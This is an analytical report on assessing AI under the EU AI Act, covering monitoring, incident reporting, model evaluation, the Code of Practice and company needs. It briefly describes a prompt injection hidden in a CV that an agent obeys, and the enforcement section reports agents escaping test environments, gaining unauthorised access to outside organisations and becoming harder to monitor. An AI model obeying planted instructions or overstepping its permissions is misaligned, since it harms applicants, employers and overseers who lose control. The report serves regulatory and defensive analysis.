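Article 72 requires the provider to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, to check that the system still meets Articles 8 to 15. Most of the data come from deployers, although police forces need not hand over sensitive operational data. A provider that already monitors its products under another EU law can add the AI checks to its existing monitoring.

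The plan belongs to the technical documentation, so the vendor must write it before the first sale. For the ranking tool it might include these signals, with invented thresholds:

| Signal | Source | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in wrongful rejections between age groups | Low-ranked applications that recruiters re-read | More than 2 points | Hold the next release, find the cause |
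| CVs with missing fields | Logs | Rise from 1% to 3% | Check for a new CV format |
| Recruiters changing the ranking | Logs | Hardly ever | Ask the city how recruiters use the tool |
| Complaints | The city's complaints procedure | Three similar ones in a month | Investigate, decide whether to report an incident |

The age gap is the hardest of these to measure because the logs record that an applicant ranked 500th, but not whether that applicant was qualified. To learn whom the tool wrongly rejected, the vendor needs recruiters to re-read a random sample of low-ranked applications, ideally without seeing the rank.

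One city also has too few applicants for a monthly check. With 1,000 qualified applicants aged over 55 each year, it has about 83 a month. Even if recruiters judged every application, the 95% interval around a 4-point gap would run from about −3 to 11 points. Data from 50 similar cities would narrow it to about 3 to 5 points. The vendor can pool data this way, which is a good reason to give it the duty, but its contracts must require the cities to supply the data.

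The vendor then uses the findings to update its Article 9 risk assessment. If a new CV format caused the missing fields, the vendor adds this hazard to its risk file, corrects the software and repeats the tests.

No official template for the monitoring plan exists yet. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding one by 2 February 2026. In the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit monitoring to their own organisation. Providers still have the same duty to monitor. Vendors of hiring tools will have three months between that deadline and the start of the high-risk rules, which is little time to renegotiate data supply with dozens of customers.

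Sources disagree about when Articles 72 and 73 begin to apply to AI in regulated products. August 2028 seems more likely, because the articles can hardly take effect before the classification rules do. But according to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems*, they have applied to most such products since 2 August 2026, because the amendment did not postpone them. A cautious manufacturer could therefore start monitoring now.

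### Serious incidents

Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The third outcome matters most for hiring. If monitoring confirms the age gap and no legitimate aim justifies it, the city's recruitment probably breaches EU law on age discrimination, and the vendor would have to report the breach.

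Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. It must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case by these deadlines:

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |
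| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. If the vendor sold the same biased version in several countries, it might have only two days to report. Its first report can be incomplete.

The deadline can run from the day the deployer becomes aware of the incident. If the city waits two weeks before telling the vendor, the vendor may have one day left, so the contract should set a shorter limit for the city.

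These rules suit sudden failures better than gradual ones. A vendor might "become aware" of an age gap when one month's figures look bad, or only when a year of data makes chance an unlikely explanation. A vendor that measures little will also notice few problems. One remedy is to state in the monitoring plan which result starts the reporting period.

The provider investigates first, and must assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authority. It must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could hamper a later search for the cause. A vendor that retrains its tool every month should therefore archive each version so that the next release does not replace the evidence.

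The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. How thoroughly it can check the provider's account depends on its powers and staff. It passes reports about fundamental rights to the national bodies that protect those rights, and must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

Some providers follow different reporting rules. Under Article 73, makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights, as do providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws. Since the 2026 amendment, providers under the AI Office's supervision report to the AI Office, which informs the national authority. The largest general-purpose models have separate incident rules.

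The European Commission had to issue guidance on serious AI incidents by 2 August 2025. It published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft clarifies what makes an incident serious, what each party must do, and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties in other EU laws. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the EU also wants to align its reporting with international efforts such as the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a database built from news reports. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has issued it.

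### When a changed system needs a new assessment

After a "substantial modification", a system legally counts as new and needs another conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment and that either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance.

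Changes are exempt if the provider planned and assessed them in advance. Just announcing monthly retraining would hardly be enough, because nobody can assess a future model without limits on how it may turn out. The provider should specify which data it will use, which parts of the model may change, and which tests each version must pass.

Suppose the vendor's file allows monthly retraining of the same type of model on recent applications. Each version must reach 80% accuracy, with an age gap of at most 2 points.

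| Change | Planned? | Effect | New assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining; accuracy 84%, gap 1.5 points | Yes | Within the limits | No |
| Retraining; accuracy 86%, gap 3.5 points | The retraining was, this result was not | Breaks the fairness limit | Yes, if the vendor releases it; it should keep the old version |
| Another company's language model replaces the ranking model | No | May affect accuracy, bias and security | Yes |
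| The vendor starts selling the tool for choosing whom to promote | No | New intended purpose | Yes |
| New colours on the results page | No | None on compliance | No |

Monthly retraining can therefore continue for years under one assessment, but small changes can add up. If the limit in the file were 0.5 points of growth in the gap per version, twelve releases that each added 0.4 points would all pass, and the gap would grow by 4.8 points in total. The vendor should compare every version with fixed limits or with the version it originally assessed.

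The definition also covers changes that "affect" compliance without specifying whether they must make it worse, so an unplanned correction that narrows the age gap might count. The EU's machinery law is clearer because a change counts only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. Reading the AI Act similarly would make sense, because otherwise providers would have a reason to delay improvements. The problem is smaller for the ranking tool, whose vendor can repeat its own internal control, than for a biometric system that needs a notified body.

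It is less clear when retraining brings an older tool under the Act. Tools sold before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, which under recital 177 of the original Act is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But these tools never had a conformity assessment in which the vendor could have planned their retraining. On a strict reading, the first retraining that affects compliance would end the exemption. If routine retraining is instead read as leaving the design unchanged, the exemption could last for years.

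*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification. The guidelines would help most if they included a worked example of regular retraining.

### The identity of a high-risk system

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, May 2026) treats the same problem as a philosophical question about what makes an updated system the same system. It describes a hospital that uses AI to sort emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak changes the mix of patients, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's engineers also modify the system. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians want a full reassessment.

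Ferrario proposes that a system remains the same if its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements it must meet in its context) and its "trustworthiness level" (how well it meets them) all stay the same. The hospital's system would probably count as new, because the fairness constraints and explanations changed its profile, unless the provider had planned for those changes. The test detects changes that checking accuracy alone would miss.

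The part about levels is less convincing. Ferrario would combine accuracy, safety, fairness and other properties into one indicator, so that a temporary decline in one is tolerable if the others stay high. This would avoid reassessing the system after every small fluctuation, but it could also let higher accuracy hide a wider age gap, as in the second row of the retraining table. The Act requires a system to meet each requirement separately. The paper offers a conceptual aid for auditors, and nobody has tested it as a compliance procedure.

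Ferrario also points out that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. Suppose the vendor retrains a separate copy for each of 50 cities on that city's own applications. If one copy discriminates, the authority must decide whether the other 49 need correcting too. The paper's checklist would help here even if one rejects its philosophical argument, because it covers version numbers, current test results, the frequency of monitoring, the triggers for action and the incident history.

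### Whether harm is increasing

A single incident report does not show whether a type of harm is becoming more common. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, first released in April, point out that Article 72 requires providers to analyse data but specifies no method. Between January and April 2026 they consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, 31 by video and 11 in writing. Forty-four people, including 29 of those consulted, also answered a questionnaire.

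Participants relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, and struggled to tell whether a particular type of incident was becoming more common. In finance, some compliance teams depended on news links that colleagues shared informally. Apart from the project's own aims, participants most often asked for more incident data that users could filter and sort. There is no common list of incident types, and participants described harm differently depending on their jobs.

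The questionnaire shows more clearly that respondents want better methods than that they find it difficult to track changes in risk. About 90% said such methods were needed or greatly needed, and 35 of the 44 said they would have time to apply them, at one to two hours per question. Mengesha and colleagues report that respondents found it hardest to know which risks were increasing or decreasing. But on the published scale, 23 rated knowing which risks were increasing as easy or very easy, and 13 rated it as hard or very hard. Either the scale is printed in reverse or the interviews suggested more difficulty than the survey. Most respondents had already discussed the project with the researchers, which may have made them more favourable to it.

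The proposed method starts with a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates exposure and harm for two periods, and classifies the trend:

| Class | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Continued monitoring |
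| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Keep existing measures |

If the evidence is too weak, the trend is "unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues tried this on conversations in which US users told chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024, of which about 2.4 million were harmful, meaning that the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they estimated 12 million, of which about 4 million were harmful. The harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, so the trend counted as "mitigating", although the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. The estimates rest largely on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which the researchers applied to other chatbots. Their model gave "mitigating" a probability of only 59%, and "unclassifiable"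 32%.

The ranking tool could produce the same pattern. If it wrongly rejected 12% of 10,000 qualified older applicants in 2028 and 9% of 50,000 in 2029, it would have become fairer, but the number of people harmed would have risen from 1,200 to 4,500. An authority would miss this growth if it saw only the rate, and might conclude that the tool had got worse if it saw only the total.

News-based databases are unlikely to record such cases because they tend to cover sudden, dramatic events. Reports under Article 73 could be a better source, but Mengesha and colleagues object that nobody has to combine or publish them. This is only partly true for high-risk systems, since the Commission hears of every serious incident and could combine the reports itself. It would still need to know how many people each system affected. The ranking tool's vendor can count the applicants its customers rank,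 so the Commission could ask for that number in the final reporting template with little extra work.

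## Assessing general-purpose AI models

A ranking tool has one use, so its vendor knows whom it affects and which errors to count. If the tool runs on another company's large language model, the model is harder to assess because it may also write software, answer medical questions and help a criminal plan a cyberattack. Its developer cannot list every use, let alone measure an error rate for each.

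The AI Act therefore has separate rules for such models. The European Parliament's research service explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A tester assesses the ranking tool by running it on realistic job applications, but assesses a model by trying hard to make it do dangerous things, including things its developer never intended. Good results in one kind of test are weak evidence of good results in the other, so a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon may still rank older applicants too low.

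### Duties and the compute threshold

All providers of general-purpose models must document the model and share certain information with authorities and with companies that build on it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are largely exempt from the documentation duty. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

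Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk":

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- track and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack and theft

A systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. Age bias in a ranking tool used by one city, for example, would probably not qualify.

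The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common approximation for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which is below the threshold. The same model trained on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, although its abilities would probably be nearly the same.

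The threshold's main advantage is that a provider can calculate the figure before training ends. But computing power keeps getting cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have the extra duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the threshold, consider capabilities as well, and give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

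### The Code of Practice as a process

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet these duties. It is voluntary, and following it neither conclusively proves compliance nor creates a presumption of conformity. Most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

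Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. For the risk of cyberattacks, a provider might go through the process like this:

1. *Adopt a framework.* The provider describes how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. *Identify the risks.* It must always consider a set list of risks, which includes cyber offence, and look for others. It then writes scenarios, such as a criminal group using the model to break into hospitals.
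3. *Model the risks.* It traces how the attack would unfold and which steps the model would make easier.
4. *Evaluate the model.* Testers give it hacking tasks, try to get round its safeguards, and explore its behaviour without a fixed script.
5. *Estimate the risk.* The provider combines the test results with other evidence, such as past attacks, to judge how likely and how severe the harm is.
6. *Compare the result with the criteria.* For example, the framework might define a tier for models that can break into a well-defended company network unaided.
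7. *Mitigate or stop.* If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. It may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on sale.
8. *Report.* It sends the AI Office a report by the time of release, with its reasons for accepting the risk and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

After release, providers update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, unless little has changed or a successor is imminent. The deadlines for incident reports largely match those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the company's systems.

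### Acceptance criteria set in advance

As in Article 9, providers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that they must do so in advance. The Code is stricter than Article 9 in some ways. It requires providers to set measurable risk tiers, with at least one above the model's current level, to justify their choices and to include a safety margin.

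The margin matters because a model that fails a test may still be able to do the task. Suppose a model fails all 50 attempts at a hacking task. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate could still be almost 6%. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean about ten successes if criminals tried 10,000 times. Testers may also have missed a better way to instruct the model, or a later software tool may make it more capable.

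Providers can still weaken their criteria, because the Code lets them update the framework. They have to record each change and explain it to the AI Office, so the Office would at least see if a provider suddenly moved a tier just before a release. The Code also accepts purely qualitative estimates, such as "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. These have the same weaknesses as the risk matrices that vendors use for hiring tools, and the possible harm is much larger.

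### Who is responsible inside the company

The Code divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. The last column shows an arrangement that the Code presumes sufficient for a large provider.

| Responsibility | Task | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise the whole risk process | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and respond to incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
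| Support and monitoring | Help and check the risk owners, and conduct risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Advise the board on whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The separation is meant to stop the person who wants to launch a model from being the only judge of its safety. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report for the European Commission published on 28 October, concentrates on this division because it needs the most clarification. The report interprets the wording, context and purpose of the rules and compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It sets priorities for providers and gives a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities.

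The AI Office can use a checklist to confirm that a company has a chief risk officer, but it is harder to check whether that person has any influence. Records of disagreements could be more informative, for example if they show whether the risk officer ever asked for a delay and what the executives did next. The Code also requires the company to give people in such roles enough staff, money, information and computing power, which is easier to verify than influence.

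### Independent evaluators and their access

Providers must normally have independent outsiders evaluate the model as well. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exceptions. A provider can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or that it could not appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. It must justify the exception in its report to the AI Office. Because of the second exception, a shortage of evaluators could leave the newest models with no outside test before release.

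The Code requires providers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, again with an exception for similarly safe models. Evaluators get the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with any available record of the model's reasoning. If they follow certain rules, the provider may not punish them for publishing what they find, and can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These protections are strong, but evaluators get this access too late to influence the launch.

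Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access to the model, little information and little time before release. The Code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. An evaluator who has a week and can only send queries may miss an ability that the company's own staff would find in a month.

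The AI Office is working on both problems. In June 2026 it invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). In November, a second *Call for participants* announced a January 2027 workshop on "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who would have access like an employee's to a company's models, staff and documents for an extended period. Its topics include which internal models they may see, what they may publish and when individual evaluators should rotate. Embedded evaluators could find problems that a short test misses, but they would also depend more on the company's goodwill and might grow close to its staff.

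### Audit cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard format for recording facts about an evaluation, such as how much access the evaluators had and who paid them. An audit card can be a separate document or part of an existing report. It covers six subjects and also states the justifications, assumptions and limitations behind the evaluation.

The researchers scored 20 reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025 to see what companies and evaluators already disclosed. Each subject in a report got 2 points for comprehensive information, 1 for minimal information and 0 for none. The table compares the average scores with what the Code now requires in providers' reports to the AI Office.

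| Subject | Average score | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | 0.75 | Why the provider chose an external evaluator, based on qualification criteria |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 | Tests, tasks and model versions |
| How they did it | 1.15 | Procedure, scoring and results |
| Access and resources | 0.35 | Access and resources given to internal and external evaluators |
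| Integrity: how auditors were selected and paid | 0.15 | Reasons for the selection; no explicit mention of payment |
| Review and communication | 1.10 | Available reports from external evaluators |

Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information on access, and 17 gave none on selection or payment. Practice also varied within companies; Google DeepMind's four reports, for example, had averages between 0.56 and 1.44.

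The scores measure disclosure, not quality. A report that admitted it had no review, and explained why, could get full marks on that subject. The team also designed the template it used for scoring. But it is easy to verify that information about payment is missing, and the gap is large enough that a somewhat different scale would hardly change the result.

The Code should give the AI Office better information, because providers must send it their full reports, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The public will learn less, because providers have to publish summaries only where necessary. The ranking tool's vendor could therefore choose a model without learning how long outsiders had tested it. Including an audit card in the published summary would take the provider little effort, and the provider could still redact confidential details.

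### COMPL-AI and the limits of benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, are much cheaper than expert evaluators. COMPL-AI, released in October 2024 by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, was an early attempt to use them for the Act. Its developers translated six broad principles, such as robustness and fairness, into measurable technical requirements and chose benchmarks for each requirement. For bias, for example, they used BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a text does not contain the answer.

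The team tested 12 language models and found weaknesses, especially in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. It also found that existing benchmarks were inadequate for some requirements. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are only of historical interest. The mapping from legal principles to scores is still useful because its steps are explicit and others can dispute each one.

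COMPL-AI appeared before the Code, which puts more emphasis on dangerous capabilities. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi and colleagues sorted about 195,000 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. None of the questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A provider could therefore score well on all of these benchmarks without testing for loss of control.

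More benchmarks would close part of the gap, but some questions need other methods. For example, researchers can test whether a model makes inexperienced attackers more dangerous by comparing people who have the model with people who do not. The Code lists these "uplift studies" alongside benchmarks and adversarial testing, and it also requires open-ended testing. Benchmarks are most useful as frequent, cheap checks that show when a model needs a closer look. They are also weak evidence of how a finished product will behave. A model with a good BBQ score could still produce an age gap in the ranking tool, where it reads whole CVs and follows the vendor's instructions.

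### When a model runs an agent

Suppose the vendor turns its ranking tool into an AI agent that screens CVs, books interviews and sends rejection emails. Nannini and colleagues explain that this creates two objects of regulation, the general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it. Duties then fall on up to three organisations:

| Organisation | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
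| Model provider | The company that developed the language model | Inform the vendor about the model; assess and reduce systemic risks if it has any |
| System provider | The vendor | Meet the high-risk requirements for the whole agent, including the software it can use |
| Deployer | The city | Follow the instructions, oversee the agent and carry out an FRIA |

A model developer that sells its own hiring agent is the provider of both the model and the system.

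A single failure can involve the model provider, the vendor and the city, even though their responsibilities are clearly divided on paper. Suppose an applicant hides the sentence "invite this candidate" in a CV, and the agent follows the instruction. The provider could have trained the model to ignore such instructions, the vendor could have made the agent unable to send invitations without approval, and the city could have checked the list before anyone received an email. Nannini and colleagues favour limiting an agent's permissions outside the language model. This is sensible, because a restriction in ordinary software still works when the model follows a hidden instruction.

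The three parties' assessments can also leave a gap, because the model provider does not know every tool its customers will connect and the vendor cannot examine the model's training. The Code narrows this gap by having model providers consider foreseeable uses in larger systems, but only for systemic risks. The vendor has to test the complete agent and repeat the tests when the underlying model changes.

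As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, discussed agents in November as a possible subject for future work.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for models. It prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues". If these are not enough, the European Commission can demand information, access to a model for evaluation, or measures to reduce risks. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's global annual turnover.

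The European Commission's *Article 92* describes when the AI Office may evaluate a model itself. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies when the information the Office has is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. It can also appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

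The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

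The requests followed two serious incidents. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a model from Anthropic, another US developer, gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office considered the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked both companies further questions about the number of incidents, the effects in the EU and changes to their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

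Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that its duties concern models on the EU market, while a developer may be testing an unreleased version. A Commission spokesman insisted in September that the Act was fully in force and that recalls were possible in extreme cases. However, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. If the Act did not cover unreleased models, the AI Office would have less power over them than over released models, whose behaviour developers understand better.

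By early December, the Commission had apparently not announced an Article 92 evaluation, a recall or a fine for any model. Four months is a short time for an investigation, and the requests may still lead to one. But the answers to them are still the providers' own statements. An open letter from three civil society organisations, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including their evaluation results.

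Staffing could be the main constraint. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising models by 2030. The Office could start by rescoring part of a provider's evaluation rather than running a full one itself. The Code already lets it ask signatories for a larger random sample of an evaluation's inputs and outputs, which its experts could score and compare with the provider's result.

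## What companies want from assessment methods

Many companies, like the AI Office, are short of people who can assess AI. But in interviews and surveys, they complain more often that they do not know what would count as a sufficient assessment.

### The surveys and interviews

Several studies asked companies in some depth what they want from assessment methods. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, interviewed companies and civil society groups for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, and Lawo, Neifer and colleagues (2025), in *Solutions & Challenges of AI Practitioners in AI Act Compliance*, interviewed people who work with AI. Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues (2026), in *From Obligation to Specification*, surveyed people who turn legal duties into technical requirements.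 *The AI Act: Road to Compliance* (2025), a guide by ECIIA, the European confederation of internal auditors' institutes, includes a survey of internal auditors. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis behind its proposal for the 2026 amendment, reports a survey of companies that had pledged through the AI Pact to apply parts of the Act early.

| Source | Date | Participants | Reasons for caution |
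|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker and colleagues | September to October 2025 | 15 interviews; a workshop with 15 stakeholders | The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and opened its networks |
| McCormack and colleagues | Published in 2025 | 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK | Found through the researchers' contacts; no machine-learning engineers |
| Lawo and colleagues | July to August 2024 | 7 practitioners in Germany | All men; the Act was only just entering into force |
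| ECIIA | July to October 2024 | Internal auditors at just over 40 companies | 39% were financial firms; equally early |
| Lai and colleagues | February to March 2026 | 15 survey respondents; 10 expert interviews | Mostly people already interested in the Act |
| European Commission | September 2025 | 44 AI Pact companies | Volunteers; about half had more than 750 employees |

None of these samples is representative of European businesses. In a survey of 15 people, one answer can change a result by almost 7 percentage points. The studies are good evidence of which problems exist, but they don't reliably measure how common those problems are.

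### Clear criteria

Companies complain most often about the lack of standards and guidance. In a public consultation by the European Commission, 62 companies that develop AI named this lack as an obstacle, and 52 were unsure which rules applied to them. Among the AI Pact companies, 75% complained about ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance.

In Lawo and colleagues' interviews, one practitioner could not tell whether human oversight meant a round-the-clock job or somebody reading a report on Mondays. Another expected two companies to judge the same facts differently.

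Of the 15 professionals interviewed by McCormack and colleagues, 11 said that standards for trustworthy AI were lacking, and eight said the same of tools for assessing it. Two wanted certificates that could be validated with numbers. Two also described financial pressure on auditors to approve their clients. In some cases, auditors discussed problems with the company before writing anything official. A numerical criterion would make such conversations less useful to the company, because an error gap of 4 points exceeds a limit of 2 regardless of what they discuss.

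Not everyone in a company would welcome a fixed limit. A senior data analyst told the researchers that specialists in sectors such as finance and insurance present several versions of a model to management, which chooses mainly by profit, even if another version is less biased. Other participants had noticed bias but expected their superiors to dismiss it. Such a limit would strengthen these employees' position and restrict their managers. Companies' answers about what they want from a method therefore depend partly on who is asked.

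### One assessment for several laws

Companies in regulated sectors often object more to proving the same thing twice than to the content of the AI Act. N26, an online bank, told Hacker and colleagues that the Act's conformity assessment overlaps by about 90% with German rules on banks' risk management. Tiplu, which makes hospital software, wants its existing notified body to add the AI requirements to its checklist instead of starting a second procedure. A small legal technology firm asked for a table showing which requirements of one law a company has already met by complying with another. The study's policy brief, *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), concludes that overlapping EU laws are a bigger obstacle than the AI Act itself.

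The 90% overlap is one bank's estimate of its own duties, and the remaining 10% may matter most to customers. A bank can validate a credit model thoroughly to protect itself from bad loans without checking whether the model wrongly rejects more applicants from one group. N26 and Tiplu both named human oversight as a new element. A shared assessment would have to show such additions clearly instead of treating a high overlap as full compliance.

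It is easier to reuse evidence across assessments than to reuse conclusions. The ranking tool's vendor could measure error rates by age once and use the results in its risk file and technical documentation, and the city could use them in its two impact assessments. They would still have to assess the 4-point gap separately under each law. The 2026 amendment allows some of this reuse by letting deployers use parts of a data protection assessment again.

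### Templates and tools that fit existing work

Most preparation still happens by hand. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 27% of respondents said their organisations systematically followed developments, and 40% said theirs were experimenting or adapting their processes. Only one organisation had fully implemented its internal requirements and was monitoring them. Six of the 15 respondents relied on documented checklists, tables or wikis. Nobody collected evidence automatically or had built compliance checks into the software that tests and releases new versions.

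Nearly half of respondents spent less than ten hours a month matching legal duties to projects and checking the result, although those who made a forecast expected this time to grow. One respondent's main difficulty was finding time for the Act alongside daily delivery deadlines. A company with so little time is therefore unlikely to keep using a method that needs a separate team and database.

Companies have already started to adapt their existing processes. Practitioners told Lawo and colleagues about flowcharts for checking whether the Act applies and about reusing structures built for data protection law. An industrial engineering company asked Hacker's team for a single document per system because it expects nearly all its software to include AI within a year or two. The forklift maker Jungheinrich worried less about writing 20 or 50 documents than about keeping them up to date.

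Companies want some templates to be optional. The European Commission reports that businesses asked for more flexibility in monitoring after release and were concerned about a binding format. They seem to want a template as a safe default that they can depart from when it does not suit their product.

Many would also let AI do some of the work. Twelve of the 15 respondents to Lai and colleagues would use it to draft and structure requirements, but only six would use it to match the Act's duties to a project. Eight preferred an assistant whose output a person must approve. Most would accept an error rate of no more than 10%, which may be too generous for legal work. At a 10% error rate, a tool would make about nine mistakes on the 87 requirements that Schnitzer and colleagues counted, and one of those mistakes could be the missing bias test. Lai's team also designed its survey around a tool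 it had in mind, so the respondents' interest is weak evidence that companies would choose such tools over a good standard.

### Information from suppliers

A company cannot assess information that its supplier withholds. Ten of the 15 professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to put blind faith in other firms' compliance, and participants doubted that even a site visit would show whether those firms comply.

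Language models make this harder. Jungheinrich told Hacker and colleagues that the provider cannot tell the deployer everything the deployer needs to know, because the provider does not know what the system will be used for. BMW pointed to companies that adapt a general-purpose model so extensively that they take on duties for the result. Some of these duties, such as having a strategy for complying with copyright law, depend on facts that only the original developer knows. The small legal technology firm said that it had no real insight into how open-source models had been trained.

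A useful supplier for the ranking tool would report its model's known weaknesses in reading CVs, announce model changes in advance and keep the old version available while the vendor repeats its tests. The written agreement that Article 25 now requires will not help a small vendor much if a large model developer dictates the terms. A standard list of what suppliers must disclose would help the vendor more than a right to negotiate.

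### Large firms, small firms and internal auditors

Large companies mostly ask for consistency. SAP, the German software group, told Hacker's team that it preferred one European law to 27 national ones. But it criticised overlapping incident reports and wanted legislators to trust manufacturers more. In the European Commission's AI Pact survey, 57% of respondents expected fragmented supervision to cause problems.

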